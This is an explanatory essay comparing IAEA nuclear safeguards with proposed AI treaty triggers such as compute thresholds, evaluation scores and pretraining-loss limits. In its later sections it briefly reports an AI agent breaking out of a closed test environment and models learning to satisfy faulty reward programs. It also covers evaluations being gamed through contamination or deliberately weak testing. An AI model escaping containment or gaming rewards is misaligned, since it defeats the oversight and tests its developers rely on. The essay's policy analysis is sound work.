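At the end of 1993 the secretariat began a review of the whole system. It made some changes under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. Other changes needed new legal powers, and in 1997 the Board approved a model agreement granting them, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must give information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and must let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, which limits its value against the governments most likely to cheat.

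If a country has both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol, the secretariat can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Staff base this judgment on everything they know. They must first finish their evaluation, resolve any inconsistencies and find no indication of diverted or undeclared material. The lack of any indication does not prove that no such material exists, and Blix told the Board that no safeguards system could offer absolute assurance.

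According to Mayhew, the first such conclusion for a country usually takes between four and ten years. The staff must then review it every year, and by 2020 they had failed to renew it only once, for Libya. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had both agreements. For 61 of the others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

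A favourable judgment also means fewer inspections. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. Its used fuel contains plutonium, but a country needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. If the staff are confident that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, they can inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times. The secretariat had a practical reason to want fewer inspections, because the amount of material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent in the five years before 2014 and the budget did not keep pace.

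### The quarrel over the state-level concept

The secretariat calls this approach the state-level concept. For each country, a group of analysts starts with the technically plausible routes the country could take to obtain material for a bomb. One route might be to remove used fuel from a declared reactor and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. The group then decides how inspectors could detect each step, which steps matter most and how much effort to spend on them. The IAEA says this analysis involves no judgment about whether the government wants a bomb.

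The analysts also consider six "state-specific factors". These are the type of safeguards agreement the country has and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it, its nuclear industry and related skills, the quality of its own accounting system, which inspection methods are practical there, how well the government cooperates, and the IAEA's past experience in the country. Two countries with identical reactors can therefore receive different inspections.

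The secretariat had told the Board about the concept in 2005, but serious opposition began only in June 2012. Mayhew attributes this partly to a 2010 speech by the head of safeguards, which made an established practice sound new, and to the annual report presented in 2012, which gave operational details that some diplomats had never noticed. He also cites the Board's 2011 finding, based largely on American intelligence, that Syria had breached its obligations. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, adds that President Putin told Russia's ambassadors in July 2012 to defend national interests more vigorously, and that Russian diplomats knew how many of the senior staff behind the reforms had come from American government laboratories and agencies.

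Russia led the critics, although as a nuclear-weapon state it has no full safeguards agreement of its own. It accused the secretariat of taking decisions "behind closed doors". The Director General's first answer, the 11-page *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA 2013), made matters worse. At the Board meeting, one senior official said that the state-level concept differed from an earlier reform called integrated safeguards, and another said they were the same.

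The secretariat then held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and wrote a much longer answer, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not be used to impose the Additional Protocol on countries that had not accepted it. It also promised that checking declared material would remain at the core of the work.

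Russia objected mainly to the use of information from third parties, such as other governments. Berdennikov warned that interested parties could plant false accusations, and that intelligence services might use the IAEA to check their own reports. He wanted the secretariat to disclose where any outside information came from and defend it before the Board. The secretariat replied that the overwhelming majority of its information came from the inspected countries and its own work, and that it checked the rest rigorously, but it did not offer full disclosure. An accused country can hardly answer evidence it has never seen. But governments may stop sharing what they know if they must reveal their sources, and disclosure would also help a country that really was hiding something.

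Russia had itself supplied such information. Hibbs recounts that in the early 1990s Russia told the IAEA about South Africa's past weapons work. In 2002 Russia supported the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The inspectors correctly found no sign of a revived programme.

Berdennikov also disputed the secretariat's claim that all six factors were objective. He singled out cooperation and past experience, which he said depended on the staff's opinion. This criticism has some force. Anyone can count a country's late reports, but deciding whether three late reports justify an extra inspection takes judgment.

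The underlying dispute was about who had the right to approve the change. The secretariat held that the Board had already authorised it to carry out safeguards agreements, and asked the Board only to "take note" of its reports. Specialists disagree about what that phrase means. Mayhew says people at the IAEA usually take it as approval, whereas Rockwood calls it a neutral acknowledgement. Because the phrase was ambiguous, the secretariat could go ahead without critics having to say they had agreed.

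In September 2014 the IAEA's General Conference, in which every member has a seat, adopted a compromise by consensus. The secretariat could continue, starting by updating its existing plans for 53 countries. It had to consult each country closely, get its agreement to the practical arrangements for any new measures in the field, and keep the Board informed. By the end of 2019 the secretariat had plans for 131 countries, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with full agreements.

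The critics had won more consultation but no power to approve the concept itself. At a treaty meeting in 2025, Russia was still asking for a complete report that the Board could approve (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

### Who may find a breach

The IAEA's secretariat can report that it found uranium traces at an undeclared site, or that a government's explanation isn't credible. But under the agency's founding statute, the Board decides whether this amounts to non-compliance and, if so, reports the country to the Security Council.

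The IAEA's glossary defines non-compliance as a violation of a country's obligations under its agreement. Read literally, this could cover a late form, so the Board has to decide how serious a breach must be to count. Its decisions have varied with the circumstances. In 1992 Romania's new government admitted to violations under the old regime, and the Board reported them to the Security Council only "for information purposes". In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. A year later it did find Iran non-compliant, after Iran had hidden a much larger programme for almost two decades. Those differences could justify different treatment, but South Korea was also an ally of several influential Board members.

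Iran came before the Board again in June 2025. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, had reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites, in work dating mostly from before 2004, and had failed to explain it. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Weeks earlier, Kondratenkov had told the treaty meeting that Iran "strictly complies with its obligations". Governments divided largely along political lines over whether the facts supplied by the secretariat amounted to non-compliance.

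Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The Board had not authorised any attack. Grossi said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, but Iranian officials accused him of preparing the ground for the war, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The formal separation between the staff's findings and the Board's verdict did little to protect the inspectors' access.

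The suspension also left a gap in the count. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the old goal was to detect the loss of even one within a month. *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* (Sokolski, 2025), an October presentation, listed the location of all Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges among the things inspectors still needed to learn. By then, Britain, France and Germany had brought back UN sanctions. In November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran responded by ending its September agreement with Grossi on renewed inspections.

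### What carries over to AI

The IAEA's members gave the secretariat more room for judgment only after the fixed criteria had publicly failed in Iraq. Even then, many accepted it only with written limits, and the argument over those limits came about twenty years later. The secretariat might have avoided some of that argument by explaining its methods earlier. Its staff could at least point to decades of routine inspections. A new AI agency would have no such record, so if it asked for broad discretion at the start, governments would have to trust people whose work they had never seen.

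Inspectors still weigh and measure declared material, and they compare the results with satellite images, trade records and the government's own account. A mismatch in such a comparison started the investigation in North Korea. An AI agency could likewise check what laboratories say about their models against compute reports, even if it did not treat any particular total as proof of danger.

But nuclear material is easier to track than an AI model. Plutonium is a physical substance, so a country that moves 8 kilograms out of a store has 8 kilograms less there. Copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would show nothing missing. Nuclear inspectors also know what a bomb needs, whereas an AI agency's staff would often have to work out whether a model was dangerous at all.

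The amount of material needed for a bomb also changes slowly. Cochran and Paine's figure differs from the IAEA's by a factor of roughly eight, and the agency has kept its figure for decades. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute threshold would be off by a factor of eight in less than two years.

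## What better algorithms do to a compute threshold

A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better architectures, better data and more efficient ways to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such improvements let a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. A treaty that limits only compute does not prevent the second.

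The first effect determines how far the threshold would have to move. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then to hold capability constant for t months the agency needs

new threshold = old threshold ÷ 2^(t/h).

The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate the halving time h at about 8 months. At that rate, the compute requirement halves three times in 24 months, so a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall by a factor of 8. With a halving time of 4 months, it has to fall by a factor of 64 over the same period. The last column below assumes the chip speed in MIRI's draft, in which 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days.

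| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after 24 months | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 11 days |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 hours |

Drafters can postpone the first cut by initially setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. If they set it at a tenth of that level, the margin lasts about 27 months at the slowest of these rates and less than 7 months at the fastest.

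### How fast the requirement falls

Even the 8-month figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months, so after two years the threshold should be between 3.6 × 10²² and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Their halving time is also an average over uneven progress. Scher and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once, and the next such jump might come with little warning.

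Later estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, halving every two to three months. The analysis fitted a line through the models that had reached each level with the least training compute so far. Its capability scores came from finished models, so it also captured gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training, whereas Ho and colleagues concentrated on pretraining.

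A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the estimate was so high largely because of a few wasteful models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. When such a developer is first to reach a new level of capability, a more efficient rival can match it soon afterwards with a fraction of the compute, even if nobody has invented anything new. The high estimate partly measures this catching up, while most earlier researchers tried to measure how quickly the best methods improve.

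The right rate for a treaty depends on how the drafters chose the threshold. If they based it on the most efficient training run known at the time, the lower rate is probably more accurate. If they set it just below the compute used by the first model with some dangerous skill, that model may have used more compute than necessary, and the threshold could fail much sooner than Ho and colleagues' rate suggests.

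Laboratories also differ in efficiency at any given moment, so a single compute threshold can allow them to train very different models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the American start-up matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, around half as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 used in 2020. Magic compared how well the models predicted unseen text before any reinforcement learning, and its compute advantage ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold depending on the rival and the kind of text. Under MIRI's draft, Magic's run would be legal with permission, while DeepSeek's would exceed the ban's threshold several times over.

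Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the Transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced grows with scale. A gain measured on the largest runs could therefore overstate what a laboratory can do at 10²³ FLOP. That would help a treaty with a low threshold, but Magic's result suggests that drafters shouldn't rely on it.

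The pace may also have changed during 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines data OpenAI published on 13 of its models. It finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of this, so the figure does not measure efficiency gains alone. METR did not find an equal acceleration in a general capability index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

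### What the count leaves out

The formula works only if training compute covers everything that makes a model capable. If the treaty counts only pretraining, the clearest problem is reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit based on pretraining loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

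MIRI's draft counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which closes part of the gap. But it gives every operation the same weight, whichever stage of training the laboratory uses it for. If a laboratory learns that it can make a model much better by moving a tenth of its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the move doesn't change its total.

The compute used in distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is harder to count. Suppose a laboratory uses a model with 600 billion parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much. Generating text doesn't adjust the large model's parameters, so it apparently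 doesn't count as training under MIRI's draft. The laboratory would need only permission for the small model, although the project used more than twice the compute at which the ban begins.

A model can also use more compute when it answers a question. One with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If its operator lets it reason for a million tokens first, it needs about a thousand times as many, and it may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The training compute is the same in both cases, so a laboratory could pass an inspection and then make the model more useful, or more dangerous, by letting it reason for longer. Scher and colleagues regard this trend as an early sign that very large training runs may become less necessary, which would weaken their proposal.

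### Frontier models below 10²⁶

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. California's legislators expected that they might have to revisit the law. They found that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose a significant catastrophic risk (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

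On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Developers usually keep such figures secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this one hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue had become too important to stay silent.

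Counting reinforcement learning and other post-training would not put those models over the threshold, because the figure already includes them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified this. "Most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post on LessWrong, thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if some of its models are below the law's compute threshold, because a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP counts as a frontier developer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. The law also requires a report with each new frontier model, but not with models below the threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. In September, Pho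 (2026) had reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the request less self-serving, though claiming to be more efficient also makes the company look good.

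Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Compute would still matter a great deal, because developers also need it for experiments and for producing training data. A limit on individual runs would not restrict most of that use.

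This is a bigger problem for some draft treaties than for others. Aguirre and Miotti's group both set their bans at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would not have stopped any model below 10²⁶, although both also require licences from 10²⁵. MIRI's ban starts a hundred times lower than the American state thresholds and might still have covered most of these models. backslashN thought the disclosure was bad for agreements that rely on compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the laboratories can say with much confidence.

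### Four ways to move the threshold

A treaty can build in a fall in advance, tie the threshold to measured progress, or let the staff or the council revise it.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for laboratories | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled fall | Immediate, on fixed dates | High | The treaty's drafters |
| Index of measured progress | As fast as the agency can measure | Moderate, since the formula is public but the result isn't known in advance | Whoever chooses the tests and models |
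| Revision by staff | Days or weeks | Low | The secretariat |
| Revision by council | Months, or never | Moderate, since debate gives some warning | Members whose votes can block a change |

A schedule for lowering the threshold is the easiest option to plan around, but any error in its rate compounds. If the treaty assumes a halving time of 8 months and the real figure is 4, the threshold will be eight times too high after two years. If it assumes 4 and the real figure is 8, the threshold will be eight times too low, and the agency will ban models that everyone considers harmless. The treaty also has to deal with training runs under way when the threshold falls. Applying the rule in force on the first day of training is fair to the laboratory, but it gives every laboratory a reason to start training shortly before the next cut.

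An index can correct itself. The agency could choose a reference capability and apply

new threshold = original threshold × least compute needed now ÷ least compute needed at the start.

To keep a compute threshold in step with better algorithms for more than a year or two, the agency would need a measure that outlasts individual tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers one method, which uses overlapping results to place models and tests on a single scale even when the models didn't all take the same tests. But the threshold would depend heavily on the method chosen. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²³ after two years if the estimated gain were threefold each year, and to 2.8 × 10²⁰ if it were sixtyfold. With differences this large, governments would soon argue about which models belong in the sample.

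The index also depends on data that laboratories have good reason to hide, since reporting an unusually efficient run would lower the limit on their next one. MIRI's draft would ease this problem, because staff could see the code and data for every run above 10²² FLOP and adjust the thresholds accordingly. Even with accurate data, the index cannot register an algorithmic improvement until somebody has trained a model with it.

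Staff can move fastest and can use confidential evidence that they couldn't publish in an index. California's legislators rejected a version of this approach when they removed from SB 53 the state Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this as one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Under the final law, a state department recommends updates each year from 2027 and the legislature decides.

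An earlier Californian bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more control. Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as recorded by ETO AGORA, a state agency would have set the compute threshold for models that a developer made by further training an existing one. The bill also required that training to cost more than $10 million, an amount that would have risen with inflation. Because chips become cheaper per operation, the same amount of training would have cost less each year while the dollar threshold rose. Indexing to the wrong quantity can therefore weaken a law every year without anyone deciding to weaken it.

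Newsom's administration now favors powers that depend less on a single number. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, authority to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and the power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors. Someone would still have to decide when to order a shutdown or impose a cap.

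If a council must vote to revise the threshold and its members can't agree, the threshold stays where it is while the capability it permits keeps rising, so a deadlock effectively relaxes the limit. If the threshold falls on a schedule, it keeps falling during a deadlock. MIRI's thirty-day emergency power lets staff act first, but the threshold still returns to its old level if the council does nothing. It might be better to schedule the fall and let the council suspend it, so that governments wanting a looser limit would have to win the vote. Staff would publish an index so that members know what a suspension would permit.

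### The supercomputer export limits

The United States has had to revise a computing threshold many times. In the 1990s it restricted exports of powerful computers, partly because they can help design nuclear weapons. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996 companies needed no licence to sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, or up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, in countries such as China, India and Russia.

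After Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers, Congress tightened the rules in 1997. Companies had to notify the government of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, including Russia, and the president had to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that threshold. Ordinary computers soon exceeded it. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government classified its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon.

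President Clinton announced higher limits in 1999, twice in 2000 and again in January 2001. A year later President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit. Meanwhile, Congress had shortened its own waiting period to 60 days. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that the controls did not work, partly because buyers could link many smaller machines together. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

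These limits rose, whereas an AI threshold would have to fall. The government wanted to control exceptional machines, but machines of any given speed spread each year until they were too common to control. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study of the export rules, explained that a useful threshold has to lie below the performance that dangerous applications require and above that of machines too widespread to control. If the second level overtakes the first, no threshold will work. Cheap hardware raised the lower end of this range for supercomputers, and in AI better algorithms also bring down the upper end by reducing the compute that dangerous applications require.

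### How low the threshold can go

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what they call the enforcement breaking point. Once the compute needed for a violation falls below this point, it fits in a site that inspectors can't find. They place the point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for data centres that nobody tries to hide.

A site with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling equipment like that on many commercial buildings. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, it would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the agency cut the threshold to 1.25 × 10²³ to keep up with better algorithms, the site would reach it in 15 days, and at 1.6 × 10²² it would take less than two. Electricity records wouldn't help much in finding the site, because it would draw about 100 kilowatts. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than that, and millions of other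 businesses draw a similar amount.

Satellite images have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that identifies data centres in such images found every site larger than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Inspectors can also follow new chips from the factory, which works at almost any threshold because so few companies can make them. But this doesn't help inspectors find chips already sold. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips and has traced about 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

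MIRI's draft would run into the problem even without hidden sites, because it lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. These would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical enough to deter cheating. If the threshold were cut eightfold, the agency would have to reduce the allowance to two chips to preserve the two-year wait. After a 64-fold cut, the allowance would be a quarter of a chip, comparable to a powerful gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if an agency could do it.

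Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict the research itself. It covers general training methods that would greatly raise capability or reduce the compute needed, as well as methods designed to evade the thresholds. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. A division of the secretariat, with a representative from each member state, would interpret this boundary and could change it. A fixed compute threshold would then depend on experts judging whether, for example, a way to train a medical model with less compute would also help someone build a more general one.

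Scher and colleagues think a ban on research into better algorithms is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But McCandlish expects AI systems to do a growing share of this research. If a permitted model can do it on permitted chips, the agency will have to monitor what existing models are used for as well as how many operations are used to train new ones.

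## Evaluation scores as triggers, and how they go stale or are gamed

A trigger that uses test scores avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. If a laboratory learns to build a dangerous hacking model with a tenth of the compute, the agency has to lower its compute threshold to catch the model. A limit on hacking scores would catch it without being changed. But a score depends on many choices that inspectors hardly face when they count operations, and a good test may be useless two years later.

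Suppose a treaty suspends any model that completes more than 60 per cent of the tasks in an agreed hacking test. The parties would have to define "completing" a task. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) mentions a test of programming agents in which the best agents pass almost two-thirds of the individual checks but fully solve only 8 of 101 tasks. Those agents would exceed a 60 per cent limit if the agency counted checks, but fall far below it if it counted fully solved tasks.

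The parties must also agree on how hard testers should try to draw out the model's best performance. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A criminal can keep trying, so an agency that allows only one attempt will underestimate the danger. A laboratory that does its own testing can get a low score by giving the model poor tools or vague instructions, and an outsider may not notice.

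The cut-off is harder to choose. A cut-off of 60 per cent makes sense only if models above it can do serious harm that models below it can't, and testing that directly would risk causing the harm. Chance can also decide which side of the cut-off a model falls on. With 100 tasks, the choice of tasks can easily move a result of 60 per cent by nearly 10 points in either direction.

A laboratory that knows the evaluation questions can train its model on them, so the agency has to keep them secret. This secrecy weakens the best argument for a fixed trigger, which is that rivals can each check it. A government whose model crossed the threshold would have to accept a result from questions it had never seen, and it might object, as Russia did to secret intelligence at the IAEA.

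### How tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified was once among the most widely cited tests of programming skill. It contains 500 problems from real open-source software, and a model solves one if its fix passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, but said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination, so high scores partly reflected memory. Many of the checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so scores were hard to interpret. A treaty that named this test in 2024 would have needed a replacement test within two years.

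A test can also become too easy. Statisticians often assume that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

On a test of 100 equally hard questions, a model whose ability matches the difficulty gets about 50 right, and a model one unit better gets 73. A model four units better gets 98, and one five units better gets 99. The same one-unit gain in ability adds 23 correct answers in the first case but only one in the second, which could easily be luck. Researchers call a test saturated when models score this close to the maximum. A fixed cut-off at 60 per cent would still work, but the agency could not use the test to set a higher limit or to measure how far a model had exceeded the cut-off.

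METR tries to delay saturation by including tasks of very different lengths. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest take a programmer many hours, and METR hired programmers to measure the times. GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5 tasks of around three hours. KIberblick reports that the length of task the best agents complete half the time now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a test's longest tasks were eight times that length, models would catch up after three doublings, or about 11 months. The testers would need a steady supply of harder tasks, and would have to pay people to spend days or weeks on each. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

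### Pachocki's stopping point

Two days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that models have not outgrown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to set shared limits. To measure the loss, a laboratory shows the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

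loss = average of −ln(p).

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so limiting one also limits the other. OpenAI measures its loss on its own private code. KIberblick lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent at a loss of 0.99 and 47 per cent at 0.76.

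Pachocki regards most AI methods as ways to use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, models should gain new skills as their loss falls, whether or not anyone has written a test for those skills. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50 per cent. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. After OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

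The measure has some advantages over ordinary tests. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and Lorica agrees that it has held up while many tests became obsolete. Private code also reduces the risk of contamination. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, quotes a speaker who calls OpenAI's internal code its best test of this kind, because "we know [it] is not out there".

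Under Pachocki's rule, developers would stop at an agreed limit based on loss "and other measurements". They would resume, with a newly agreed limit, only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Loss is a number, but someone would have to judge whether a new monitoring method was good enough to count as the milestone.

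The proposal leaves most parts of the trigger open. Pachocki names no first limit and no starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also said that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. That pause did not involve a loss limit.

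It is also unclear how a loss of 0.69 relates to danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes that the number doesn't show what a model can do. Nobody knows how low the loss can go either, since some text is impossible to predict. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would close more than a third of the gap to the lowest possible loss if that were 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it were 0.30.

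### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the exchange of data, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below, from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which merges many tests into one number.

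| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher, whereas an index limit of 140 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

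A limit on how low a model's loss may go, set just below GPT-4's loss, might have allowed most of the progress of the next few years. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It has since fallen quickly, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have during that period.

Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is probably very capable, so a loss below the legal limit would be a good reason to examine the model closely. However, a loss above the limit would not prove that a model is safe.

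Kaplan also worries that developers who can't improve pretraining under such a limit will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to satisfy a faulty scoring program instead of doing what its developers want. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

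Epoch AI explains that scaling up later training takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, especially for large new models. A loss limit might therefore slow developers who switch to later training for a while, even if it didn't stop them. But in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a loss limit as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance and developers add other limits later.

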